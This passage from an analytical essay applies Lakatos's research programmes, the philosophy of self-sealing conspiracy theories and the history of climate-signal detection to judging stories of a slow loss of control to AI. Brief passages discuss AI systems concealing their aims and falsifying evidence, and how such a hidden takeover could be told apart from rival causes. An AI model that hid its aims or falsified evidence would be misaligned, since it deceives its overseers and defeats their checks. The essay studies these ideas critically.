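So a Marxist who wanted to repair the theory could go back to a version that made falsifiable predictions, an option psychoanalysts didn't have. Popper's account of "the followers of Marx" is too broad, though, because Bernstein was one of them and he gave up the predictions he thought had failed.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos had been a communist but became a dedicated opponent of Marxism in Britain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. He agreed with Popper about Marxism but not about science. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that scientists rarely drop a theory because facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew that it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. Lakatos thought that some of Newton's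 followers would have been as much at a loss as some Marxists if Popper had asked them what would make them give up the theory.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they can change. Lenin's claim that a "labour aristocracy" was bribed belongs to the belt, and Marxists can do without it. The CPBML, a British communist party, accepts Lenin's analysis of uneven capitalist development but calls his account of the labour aristocracy inadequate.

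Lakatos thought it normal to change a research programme's "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, and he judged the programme by what the changes led to. He called a programme progressive if the changes produced new predictions that were later confirmed. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its supporters changed it only to absorb facts they already knew, and he put Marxism in this class. Marxists had predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer, that revolution would come first in the most industrial society and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. They explained each failure, but he thought they had "cooked up" every explanation afterwards.

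His rule makes sense in terms of probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives Marx's theory a 30% chance of being true. They think workers in rich countries have an 80% chance of choosing reform over revolution if the theory is false, and a 20% chance if it is true, since something like colonial profits might get in the way. When the workers choose reform, belief in the theory should fall to about 10%. A Marxist can then add colonial profits to the theory to explain this, but the addition doesn't restore belief to 30%, because the 20% already allowed for such complications. A successful new prediction could restore it. If some further event has a 70% chance under the revised theory and a 10% chance if the theory is false, seeing it would raise belief from 10% to about 43%. If the event didn't happen, belief would fall to about 3%.

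Lakatos was a little unfair to Lenin, who did make new predictions. Lenin thought reformist labour parties would appear in every imperialist country but were unlikely to prevail for long in several of them, because the powers were fighting too hard over the spoils. Such parties dominated the labour movement in Britain, Germany and elsewhere for most of the century. He also wrote that nobody could seriously think it possible to organise most workers under capitalism, but by the 1980s more than three-quarters of Swedish employees belonged to unions. He was more accurate about war, expecting the great powers to keep fighting over the division of the world. They fought another world war within twenty-five years, although the four rich countries he named haven't fought one another since.

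The bribery claim also implies that workers in Britain and France should have suffered when those countries lost their empires. Instead, their wages rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. A defender can answer that profits kept coming from investments in the former colonies, but that is a further assumption that would need to produce a new prediction of its own. In a longer 1970 paper, Lakatos distinguished changes to a theory that only make new predictions from changes whose new predictions also come true. Lenin's change was mostly of the first kind. It is a more respectable failure than an empty excuse, but it gives no reason to restore Marxism's lost credibility.

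### Burawoy's defence

The sociologist Michael Burawoy accepted Lakatos's standard but came to the opposite conclusion. In *Marxism as Science* (Burawoy, 1990), he argued that Marxism had on the whole been a progressive programme, because successive generations had responded to historical surprises with new theories, some of which had made successful predictions. He made an exception for Soviet Marxism, which he thought had stopped learning from history. He also had no wish to protect Marx from criticism, writing in 1977 that Marx was dead and "doesn't have to be saved" (quoted in Paret, *For an organic public sociology*).

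His best example is Leon Trotsky, who argued in 1906 that workers could take power in backward Russia sooner than in an advanced country. This was a risky prediction, since most Marxists thought Russia needed a long period of capitalism first, and it came true in 1917. The prediction also answers Lakatos's charge that Marxists explained the Russian revolution only after it had happened. Marx and Engels had written in 1882 that a revolution in Russia might set off one in the West.

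But Trotsky also predicted that Russian workers couldn't stay in power without help from revolutions in Europe. Those revolutions failed, and the Soviet state lasted until 1991. Trotsky explained the state's survival by arguing that a bureaucracy had taken power from the workers. Many people agree with him about the bureaucracy, but this explanation let him defend his prediction whether the state survived or collapsed. Marxists also made a great many predictions between 1848 and 1917, so a few bold ones would probably have come true by luck. Burawoy therefore has to count Kautsky's failures as well as Trotsky's success when he judges the programme.

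The two sides also disagree about what the hard core contains. Bernstein had divided Marxism into a pure part, on which the whole theory rested, and an applied part, which could be given up without damaging the rest. He put Marx's description of where capitalist society was heading in the pure part, so he considered a failure there serious. Burawoy took the core from the general theory of history in Marx's 1859 preface, so the specific forecasts fall outside it. In that preface, Marx claims that no form of society perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. Anyone who accepts this claim can treat each further decade of capitalism as proof that it still had room to develop them.

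### When to give up

Lakatos never said how long people may stay with a degenerating programme. He thought a new programme could take decades to succeed, and that it was not dishonest to stick with a failing one and try to turn it round if its supporters kept its record public. His friend Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who doubted that science had any fixed method, asked why someone allowed to wait shouldn't wait a little longer. *Reconstructing Lakatos* (Motterlini, 2001) describes Lakatos's struggle to defend reason against this challenge.

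Feyerabend was right that Lakatos gives no deadline for abandoning a theory. But Lakatos did compare programmes, and he thought scientists tend to move from a degenerating one to a progressive rival. German socialists had a rival programme from Bernstein, who expected unions and strikes to improve workers' lives and win votes for the party. The Prussian data mostly support him. A socialist in 1910 could see whose forecasts were doing better without deciding whether Marxism was finally refuted. People can also lower their confidence in a theory after each failure without choosing a day to abandon it.

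Marx's forecast was testable as the *Manifesto* stated it, but the version Popper's friends defended in 1919 was unfalsifiable. Several of the changes in between were reasonable at the time, and no single change made the theory unfalsifiable. The loss of testability shows only when someone compares the dated versions and checks what each one still ruled out. Slow AI failure stories have begun to accumulate a similar history of revisions. Christiano's 2020 clarification, for example, moved the test of his story from people's wealth to their share of influence.

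## Conspiracy theories and the charge of self-sealing

Marx's followers had to find a new explanation each time one of his predictions failed. People who believe in a secret plot can explain missing or contrary evidence from the start, because competent plotters would hide the real evidence or plant false evidence. Philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about whether this built-in explanation is a fault in conspiracy theories, and their arguments also apply to slow AI failure scenarios.

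### Watergate and the demand for falsifiability

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the secret actions of a small group. He asked whether philosophers could reject a whole class of these theories in advance, as David Hume had tried to do with reports of miracles. He concluded that they couldn't, because every feature he listed of the bad theories also fits two real conspiracies, Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair. In Iran-Contra, Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

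Keeley's main example was the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995. A policeman stopped Timothy McVeigh that morning because his car had no licence plates, and a jury later convicted him of the bombing. Sceptics wondered why a man capable of planning such an attack would flee in a car sure to attract the police. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) also denied early news reports that it had known about the bomb beforehand. According to one popular theory, ATF agents had been watching the bombers, lost track of them, and then let McVeigh take all the blame to cover up their incompetence.

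A conspiracy theory is attractive because it explains everything the official account explains and also the loose ends that account leaves. But Keeley pointed out that even the best possible theory shouldn't fit all the available data, because some of the data are false.

Keeley was more sympathetic to how believers treat missing evidence. Conspirators try to avoid detection, unlike neutrinos, which are just hard to detect. Someone who suspects a cover-up therefore has a principled reason to expect misleading evidence. Richard Nixon and Oliver North, who ran much of the Iran-Contra operation, both used their positions to obstruct investigators. Keeley thought that people who strictly demanded falsifiability would have dropped both cases too early and might never have uncovered the conspiracies.

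Keeley thinks the problem arises later, when the evidence still hasn't appeared. The ATF theory at first involves only a few agents and their superiors. When the FBI investigates and reports no ATF plot, believers have to conclude that the FBI is in on it too, along with any journalists who found the truth and kept quiet. They end up distrusting so many institutions that they have little reason to believe anything. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial, since people who could fake six million deaths could fake almost any other fact about the period.

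An invented example shows how a reasonable person could allow for a cover-up and still change their mind. Suppose they give a plot a 10% probability. If the plot is real, there is a 5% chance that the plotters control every official inquiry. Otherwise, each inquiry is honest and has an 80% chance of exposing them. One clean inquiry then has a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24 if the plot is real, and it is certain if there is no plot. Belief should fall to

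0.10 × 0.24 / (0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90) ≈ 2.6%

After three inquiries find no plot, the probability that one exists should be about 0.6%. Further inquiries can never bring it below about 0.55%, because no inquiry can count against a plot that controls them all. This self-sealing remainder is tiny, and believers can enlarge it only by assuming from the start that the plotters are probably very powerful.

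Keeley went too far when he wrote that a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" a conspiracy theory. A lack of evidence is at best neutral, as with the missing sabotage by a supposed fifth column, because it can't be more likely if there is a plot than if there isn't one.

### The case against self-sealed beliefs

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule took up the charge in a 2009 article, *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures*, writing that conspiracy theories have a "self-sealing quality" that makes them particularly immune to challenge. Because they expected ordinary rebuttals to fail, they proposed "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would join groups of believers and raise doubts from inside. Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, attributes the article's importance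 mostly to Sunstein's prominence. The proposal could easily backfire. Believers often suspect that their critics secretly work for the government, and if some critics did, believers would have a good reason to discount what critics told them.

A more exact version of the charge comes from M. Giulia Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*. She reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for a belief in a conspiracy C that its holder has insulated from all the counter-evidence E they could normally come across, so that

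P(C given E) = P(C)

She sets aside exotic evidence, such as what a time traveller might see. Someone might believe that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. Under her definition, the belief isn't a conspiracy theory if they would give it up after acupuncture failed to cure their flu, although most people would call it one.

Napolitano argues that it is never rational to hold a belief that no evidence could change. New evidence leaves a rational person's belief unchanged only if they were already certain or if the evidence is equally likely whether the belief is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). Nobody can reasonably be certain of a secret plot. Some evidence can be irrelevant to a belief, but she thinks all of it could be irrelevant only to a very vague claim, such as that somebody was behind the September 11 attacks and is hiding the truth. That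 claim fits whatever investigators find, but it predicts nothing and explains very little.

A more specific theory is that officials had the explosive nano-thermite planted in the Twin Towers. If so, investigators should have found plenty of residue, and their failure to find it counts against the theory. Believers can answer that the investigators lied, but if they revise the theory after every finding, they are no longer responding to the evidence.

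Boudry and Hofhuis (2024), in *On epistemic black holes*, apply the charge of self-sealing to any belief system that posits intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection. Conspiracy theories are their most obvious case, but the description also fits the beliefs behind the witch trials. They call these systems epistemic black holes and argue that self-sealing makes alternatives multiply and the choice between them arbitrary.

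### The problem of rival plots

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, sets out the argument about alternatives in full, starting from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that events usually leave many more traces than anyone would need to work out what happened. A murderer who wants to leave no evidence has to remove the footprints, fingerprints and flakes of skin separately, because removing one leaves the others. A conspiracy involves more people over a longer time, so it should leave even more traces.

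Real conspiracies fit this pattern. By about 9.30 on the evening of September 11, the director of the CIA could tell the president that al-Qaeda was responsible. Investigators later identified every hijacker, and evidence from many separate sources pointed to the same organisation. When Osama bin Laden officially claimed responsibility in 2004, his confession added almost nothing to the evidence.

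If a plot seems to have left no such traces, its believers have to suppose that the plotters were clever and powerful enough to remove them. But if one group could have done that, so could others. The lack of evidence against the CIA fits a CIA plot with a perfect cover-up, and the same is true of the Mafia. Missing evidence therefore can't support one of these plots more than another. Even a document that incriminates the Mafia doesn't help decide between them, because the CIA might have forged it.

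Suppose there are ten equally plausible plots, only one of which can be real. If the evidence fits them all equally well, they stay equally plausible. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so none can be above 10%, even for someone who is certain that there was a plot.

The assassination of President Kennedy seems to have produced this result. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone. Asked who was behind the killing, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA, 5% Cuba, and 3% each named Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union and the Ku Klux Klan. No more than a quarter of the people who believed in a plot named any one of these suspects.

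Boudry also gives a recipe for making a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist calls the official account a cover story, collects the details it leaves unexplained, and finds someone who benefited. The theorist then treats missing evidence as a sign of the plotters' skill, contrary evidence as forgery, and critics as accomplices or dupes. The recipe works even on real conspiracies. Some people believe Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the Watergate break-in to get rid of him. Since people will produce such theories about any major event, whether or not there was a plot, the existence of a theory has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of a plot.

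People only know about the conspiracies that someone exposed, so others may have stayed secret. Boudry accepts this, and some philosophers think it is a reason to take conspiracy theories more seriously. But it is only a reason to think that some secret conspiracies exist, and it doesn't show which events they were behind.

Rival scientific theories can also fit the same evidence. Boudry answers that new evidence may rule out one of them, whereas a theory that posits a plot with a perfect cover-up would still fit.

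### Three meanings of "self-sealing"

Philosophers called particularists think that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Some of them reply that critics use "self-sealing" in three ways. It can mean that believers resist counter-evidence to some extent, which is true of nearly everyone and often sensible. It can mean that believers could always find a way to explain counter-evidence away, which is true of every theory, as Duhem and Quine showed. Or it can mean that believers actually dismiss all counter-evidence. Only this last kind is a fault, and particularists say that critics have mostly supported the accusation with anecdotes about frustrating arguments, which the other side probably found just as frustrating.

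Particularists also object to the claim that rival plots are equally well supported. Two theories can fit the same evidence without being equally probable, because one may need assumptions that are much less plausible. If one plot starts out forty times as probable as another, evidence that fits both equally well doesn't change that ratio.

This is a good reply to the conclusion that the choice between plots is arbitrary. But anyone who gives it has to accept that the missing evidence did not make one plot more probable than the other. The difference in probability came from what people already knew about motives and opportunities, so a believer has to defend the theory on those grounds.

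The philosophers Nina Poth and Krzysztof Dolega (2023) distinguish desperate rescues of a theory from glorious ones, terms they take from Michael Strevens. In a glorious rescue, someone saves an unlikely-looking theory with a further assumption and turns out to be right, as with Neptune and Watergate. A rescue is desperate when the theory was already improbable and each new assumption seems to serve only to save it. Poth and Dolega admit that the difference is one of degree and that many glorious rescues may have looked desperate at the time. Their analysis doesn't settle, for instance, whether it is reasonable to believe that the CIA was involved in the American crack epidemic.

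Defending a conspiracy theory by claiming a cover-up can be more reasonable when there is independent evidence of the cover-up. One of the doctors who carried out Kennedy's autopsy burned the first draft of his notes, and an FBI agent flushed a note from Oswald down a toilet at his superior's request. These facts make it more reasonable to think that some evidence is missing. They are much weaker evidence of a plot, because the FBI might have been embarrassed that it had known about Oswald and failed to stop him.

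People can also disagree about how many participants a cover-up would need. The physicist David Grimes estimated that one medical conspiracy alleged by Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research linked a vaccine to autism, would need at least 25,000. Wakefield answered that it had taken five. Grimes had counted everyone who worked for the big drug companies, most of whom would have known nothing about it, while Wakefield left out everyone who later defended the five. The theory's probability depends heavily on which figure is closer, and the definition of a conspiracy theory doesn't settle that.

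### Conversations that changed believers' minds

Psychologists can test whether believers dismiss all counter-evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) did so with 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories. Each person described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed this into a single statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the person's evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the statement again.

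The treatment reduced belief by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their experiment in two new studies with 2,193 people, removing one feature of the conversation at a time. They report that the model remained about as persuasive when they told people it would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, or halved the length of its answers, though these comparisons could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The effect shrank sharply only when they told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned arguments.

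In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on beliefs about COVID-19 and found a smaller effect, perhaps because health matters more to people personally. The last column below gives the share of participants who went from believing the theory to doubting it.

| Experiment | What people received | Average fall in belief (points) | Became doubters |
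|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, study 1 | full conversation | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| | conversation without facts | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Costello and colleagues, study 2 | full conversation | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| | one tailored message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| | conversation on another topic | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| Ballot and colleagues | conversation about COVID-19 | 7.1 | 12% |
| | control | −0.8 (a slight rise) | under 1% |

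Trust in machines doesn't seem to explain why people changed their minds. When Ballot and colleagues told participants that they were talking to a human, belief fell by nearly twice as much. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found that telling participants this made little difference.

The method also worked soon after the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). This is more surprising, because the model had little established evidence to use so early.

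These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that believers generally dismiss all counter-evidence, though they don't rule out that some do. After the full conversation in study 2, average belief was still about 66 out of 100, and more than three-quarters of the believers hadn't become doubters. People who agree to discuss their beliefs in a study may also be more open-minded than those who wouldn't. Under Napolitano's definition, a belief still counts as self-insulated if evidence can lower it only to a certain level, so one conversation can't show that a belief isn't insulated.

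People can be open to persuasion and still judge evidence poorly. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the model to argue for or against it, and the model could persuade people in both directions. Some of its claims were false, and the researchers had it correct them afterwards.

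### Whether the theory or the believer is at fault

The philosopher Steve Clarke argues that whether a theory is self-sealing depends on how its promoters behave. He compares bad conspiracy theorists to scientists who stick with what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme. Another philosopher, Lee Basham, objected that this gives no usable standard for when to give up a theory, much as Feyerabend had objected to Lakatos. Napolitano avoids the difficulty by condemning only beliefs that no normal evidence could overturn. She also places the fault in how a person holds a belief, so the same theory can be self-insulated for one person and not for another.

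Quassim Cassam goes further and blames the believer's character. He calls a trait, attitude or way of thinking an epistemic vice if it systematically gets in the way of knowledge, as gullibility and closed-mindedness do. On his account, someone who thinks a controlled demolition brought down the Twin Towers may believe it because he is gullible, whatever reasons he gives. Some believers probably are gullible, but *Just the Facts* suggests that many may have lacked good information, if relevant facts change people's minds and friendly conversation without facts mostly doesn't. Even Boudry allows that someone surrounded by misinformation could reach a false conspiracy theory by reasonable steps.

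Self-sealing is mainly a fault in how people hold a theory. Someone who expects a cover-up can still reason well by becoming less confident each time they have to add another accomplice. The fault is adding the FBI and the press without becoming less confident, and people can defend official accounts in the same way. But a theory can also make good reasoning harder. If its proposer doesn't specify who the plotters were or how they did it, even an open-minded reader can't tell when to become less confident, and the proposer is responsible for that.

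### Other hidden causes of the same social trouble

The argument about rival plots doesn't depend on there being a plot. A slow loss of control to AI could cause more lobbying, distrust and misleading statistics, but so could several other processes that are hard to see:

- A small group of owners could be gaining political power, with AI systems that do exactly what they ask. Davidson thinks an extreme concentration of power is much more likely than everyone losing control.
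- Institutions could be chasing measurable targets without any help from AI, as New York's police did with CompStat.
- A foreign government could be secretly spreading distrust.
- Rising housing costs or competition from imports could be hurting some groups badly while national averages improve.

A Marxist could add the decay of capitalism to the list of possible causes. Anyone who reads these social problems as a sign of AI taking over, and explains the lack of clearer signs by saying the process is slow, has to let the others use the same explanation for their causes.

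Unlike the suspects in a murder, these causes can all be at work together. Evidence for one of them can still weaken the case for another. In an invented example, a slow loss of control to AI has a 10% probability and a takeover of politics by rich owners has a 60% probability, independently of each other. Either would certainly cause the trouble, and nothing else would. The probability of seeing trouble is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, and seeing it raises belief in the AI story to

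0.10 / 0.64 ≈ 16%

If researchers then establish that rich owners have taken over politics, belief in the AI story should return to 10%, because the owners are enough to explain the trouble. If they rule the owners out, AI is the only explanation left. Real trouble has more than two possible causes, so neither finding would be as decisive in practice, but someone who wants to test a slow AI failure story can still learn a lot by investigating rival explanations.

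Most of these rivals are more like competing scientific theories than perfect plots, because further evidence can distinguish between them. If housing costs are the cause, the damage should be greatest where housing is expensive, whether or not local institutions use AI. If distrust had been rising at the same rate for decades before institutions adopted AI, AI could hardly have started it. If owners are in control, they should be able to make their companies' AI systems stop lobbying.

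This advantage disappears if believers add that AI systems are hiding their aims and falsifying the evidence. A foreign intelligence service or a group of rich owners could do that too, and governments falsified statistics long before AI existed. An auditor who discovered that someone had altered the crime figures would still have to find out who did it.

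## Global warming before it could be detected

Climate scientists once forecast a slow process and admitted that its early effects would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. In its first report, published in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expected greenhouse gases to warm the Earth considerably over the next century. But it also thought unequivocal detection of this effect was "not likely for a decade or more", a line that Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) quote in *On human fingerprints of climate change*.

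The world had already warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in about a century, broadly as the theory implied. But Wigley and Barnett (1990), in the report's chapter *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, warned that natural variability "could be as large as the changes observed to date". Natural variability might have caused all the warming, or greenhouse gases might have caused 1°C of warming and natural cooling offset half of it. Depending on what else had affected the climate, the same temperature record implied that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by less than 1°C or by more than 4°C.

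Four early studies had looked for the detailed pattern of temperature change that climate models predicted, and their results were largely negative. Wigley and Barnett wrote that this failure couldn't count as evidence that there was no greenhouse signal. A sceptic could fairly have asked what would count. But Wigley and Barnett also explained that the tests were flawed because most of the models had calculated the climate that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, not the gradual change so far. Nobody had yet run a realistic model with the actual history of greenhouse gases, but other scientists could do that experiment.

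### When the signal should emerge

Climate scientists call the change they expect from greenhouse gases the signal, and all other variation the noise. A steady trend starts out smaller than the noise and eventually outgrows it. As an illustration, suppose that the temperature rises by 0.02°C a year and that natural variation has a standard deviation of 0.15°C, so about two-thirds of years fall within 0.15°C of the trend. The warming reaches two standard deviations when

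0.02 × years = 2 × 0.15

which takes 15 years.

With the same numbers, a cool year is stronger evidence against the theory the later it comes. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and expects no trend if it is false. After five years, the theory predicts only 0.1°C of warming. A year no warmer than the original average then has a probability of about 25% if the theory is true and 50% if it is false, so it should lower belief to about a third. After fifteen years, such a year has a probability of about 2% if the theory is true, so it should lower belief from 50% to about 4%.

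Real studies are harder because each year's natural variation is related to the last. The oceans store heat, so warm years tend to cluster, and a slow natural swing can look like a trend. Wigley and Barnett showed parts of a 100,000-year simulation in which random yearly disturbances sometimes produced large century-long trends. They thought such trends could reach 0.3°C per century, equal to the lower estimate of the measured warming.

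Scientists had also failed to detect warming by an earlier predicted date. Madden and Ramanathan (1980), in *Detecting Climate Change due to Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, studied temperatures at 60° north and concluded that the warming predicted by climate models should already be detectable there, but it wasn't. They suggested that the ocean might be delaying the warming by more than a decade, or that something else might be cooling the planet, and they extended the range of dates for detection to 2000.

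After the expected warming was not detected, Madden and Ramanathan allowed more time for it to appear, but they set a new deadline, and others could calculate how much the ocean delayed warming. Hansen, Johnson and colleagues did so with a simple model in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (1981). In their model, the carbon dioxide added since 1880 would have warmed the surface by 0.5°C by 1980 if the ocean stored no heat, by 0.4°C if only the top 100 metres stored heat, and by 0.25°C if heat also mixed into deeper water.

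Hansen and colleagues also faced an awkward record, because the Northern Hemisphere had cooled by about 0.5°C between 1940 and 1970 while carbon dioxide was rising quickly. They called the lack of matching warming the major difficulty in accepting the theory. Still, they predicted that carbon dioxide warming would exceed one standard deviation of natural variability in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. They wrote that volcanic eruptions could delay this by a few years at most, barring an unusual coincidence of several eruptions.

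By changing how quickly heat mixed into the deep ocean, the researchers could fit the previous century's temperatures with anywhere from 1.4 to 5.6°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. But the predicted date was the same across that range and hardly depended on how much fuel people burned before 2000, so nobody could have excused a failed prediction by picking different values. The world kept warming through both decades, even though the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo temporarily cooled the lower atmosphere.

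Wigley and Barnett chose a more cautious test. They assumed that nature could have caused all the warming so far, and asked when another 0.5°C would make that explanation untenable. Their answers ranged from 2002, with high emissions and a sensitive climate, to 2047, with low emissions and an insensitive climate. They thought better methods would detect human-caused warming sooner. Reason's *Climate Sensitivity* gives observed warming rates of 0.13 to 0.16°C per decade, which would produce the extra half degree between about 2021 and 2028. Warming has been faster in recent decades, and the world passed that point in the 2010s.

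A 45-year window makes the test easy to pass, and a late answer would have been little use for prevention. *Celebrating the Anniversary of Three Key Events in Climate Change Science* (Santer, Bonfils and colleagues, 2019) recounts a 1979 warning from a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. Because the ocean delays warming, the panel said, humanity "may not be given a warning" until considerable change was inevitable. To get an answer sooner, scientists needed to look at more than the average temperature.

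### A pattern that other causes don't produce

Sigma Xi's *How do we know that human activities have affected global climate* (2019) calls the average surface temperature a "relatively blunt diagnostic", since many things can warm the planet's surface. Madden and Ramanathan had recommended watching several variables at once, because an unrecognised cooling influence might hide the signal in one of them.

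Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had already predicted a more distinctive change in 1967. Their simple model showed that extra carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere, the layer of air nearest the ground, and cool the stratosphere above it. The cooling would be stronger at greater heights. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to escape from the surface and lower air. But the thin air of the stratosphere gets much of its heat from ozone absorbing sunlight, and carbon dioxide there helps it radiate heat into space. Other influences on the climate have different effects:

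| Cause | Troposphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| more carbon dioxide | warms | cools, especially high up |
| brighter sun | warms | warms |
| large volcanic eruption | cools for a few years | warms for a year or two |
| sulphate pollution | cools | changes little |
| loss of ozone | changes little | cools, especially lower down |

If the sun had caused the warming, both the lower and upper atmosphere should have warmed. Cooling in the upper atmosphere and warming in the lower therefore point to carbon dioxide rather than the sun, whereas either cause would warm the surface.

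In 1990 Wigley and Barnett weren't convinced that a cooling stratosphere above warming air would settle the matter. Ozone loss could also cool the stratosphere, and there was some reason to think natural variability might produce a similar contrast. A model could also be right about the stratosphere and badly wrong about the air below, where the physics is more complicated. The ozone objection was a good one, since Santer, Bonfils and colleagues attribute most of the lower stratosphere's cooling in the satellite record to ozone loss. Cooling in that layer alone is therefore weak evidence about the effect of carbon dioxide.

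The upper stratosphere, from about 25 to 50 km up, gives a better test than the surface. When Hansen and colleagues doubled carbon dioxide in their model, the stratosphere cooled by about 5°C within a few months, long before the ocean had responded. Sulphate pollution hardly affects temperatures that high. The ocean and pollution could both be used to explain a lack of warming at the surface, but neither could explain a lack of cooling in the upper stratosphere.

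### How fingerprint detection works

The German physicist Klaus Hasselmann published a method for finding such patterns in 1979. Earlier researchers had tested thousands of places on the map one by one, although neighbouring places tend to warm and cool together. Hasselmann proposed testing the whole pattern at once. The 2019 study by Santer, Bonfils and colleagues used a version of his method with these steps:

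1. Researchers run climate models with the known history of greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanoes and sunlight. They average the results from 37 models, so that much of the random variation cancels out, and extract the main pattern of change, called the fingerprint.
2. They multiply the measured temperature change at each place by the fingerprint's value there, and add up the results. This gives each year a score for how strongly the fingerprint is present.
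3. They calculate the same score for 7,200 simulated years in which neither people nor outside natural causes, such as volcanoes, change the climate.
4. They divide the trend in the real scores by the typical size of trends of the same length in the simulated ones. They count the signal as detected once this ratio passes a chosen threshold and stays above it.

A toy fingerprint could have just two values, +1 for the troposphere and −1 for the stratosphere. If the troposphere warms by 0.4°C and the stratosphere cools by 0.6°C, the score is

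0.4 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.0

If a brighter sun warms both layers by 0.4°C, the score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The average temperature rises more under the brighter sun than in the first case, but only the first case resembles the effect of carbon dioxide.

Hasselmann also showed how to give less weight to the parts of a pattern where natural variation is large. Researchers can't use this weighting to manufacture a signal as long as they estimate natural variation from simulations that don't contain one. But the method depends on those simulations varying about as much as the real climate does.

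### From "discernible" to five sigma

In its second report, completed in 1995, the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". One study behind this conclusion was *A search for human influences on the thermal structure of the atmosphere* (Santer, Taylor and colleagues, 1996), which compared atmospheric measurements from 1963 to 1987 with model predictions and found that the two became more alike over the period. The researchers thought human activity was probably part of the reason, but wrote that many uncertainties remained. According to Discover (1996), a British group also found that temperatures after 1950 increasingly matched its model, and put the chance that natural variability produced the match at less than 10%.

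These studies had changed the prediction. Researchers had struggled to find the detailed pattern expected from carbon dioxide alone, and did better after adding sulphate, a pollutant from burning coal and oil that reflects sunlight. Although a critic could call this a patch, it met Lakatos's requirement that a change to a theory's auxiliary assumptions make new predictions. People could estimate sulphur emissions from fuel use without looking at temperatures, and the pollution should cool some regions much more than others.

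The word "discernible" caused a bitter dispute. In the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of removing cautious passages from the detection chapter after its reviewers had accepted it. Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, and the IPCC replied that he had revised the text in response to comments and that the rules allowed this. The dispute was about procedure, so settling it would not have shown whether the pattern was in the atmosphere.

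Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger raised a more useful objection in *Nature* that year. They argued that an important part of the match from 1963 to 1987 disappeared over the longer weather-balloon record, from 1958 to 1995. A researcher's choice of years can sometimes determine the trend. The remedy was to keep measuring, because natural swings should tend to cancel out over a longer record while the signal should grow.

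By 2019, satellites had been measuring the temperature of the troposphere for forty years. Three groups had processed the measurements separately, correcting for problems such as drifting orbits. Santer, Bonfils and colleagues first looked for when the warming signal reached three times the standard deviation of natural variability, or three sigma, which natural variability in the models would reach about once in 741 tries. Two of the datasets passed this threshold in 1998 and the third in 2002. The datasets passed five sigma, the threshold physicists use to announce a new particle, in 2003, 2005 and 2016.

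John Christy and Roy Spencer, two prominent critics of climate models, produce the slowest dataset at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. It has consistently shown less warming than the others. A detection in that dataset is especially persuasive because nobody can easily accuse Christy and Spencer of adjusting the figures to help the theory.

Popular Science described five sigma as a "one-in-3.5 million chance-of-error certainty", but the figure is the probability that natural variability would produce so strong a match if it behaved as it does in the models, not the probability that the theory is wrong. Santer, Bonfils and colleagues called that assumption critical and calculated that the models would have to underestimate natural swings lasting 30 to 40 years by a factor of two or more to undo even the three-sigma result. They found no sign of such an underestimate over shorter periods,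 but forty years of data is too short a record to test swings of that length well.

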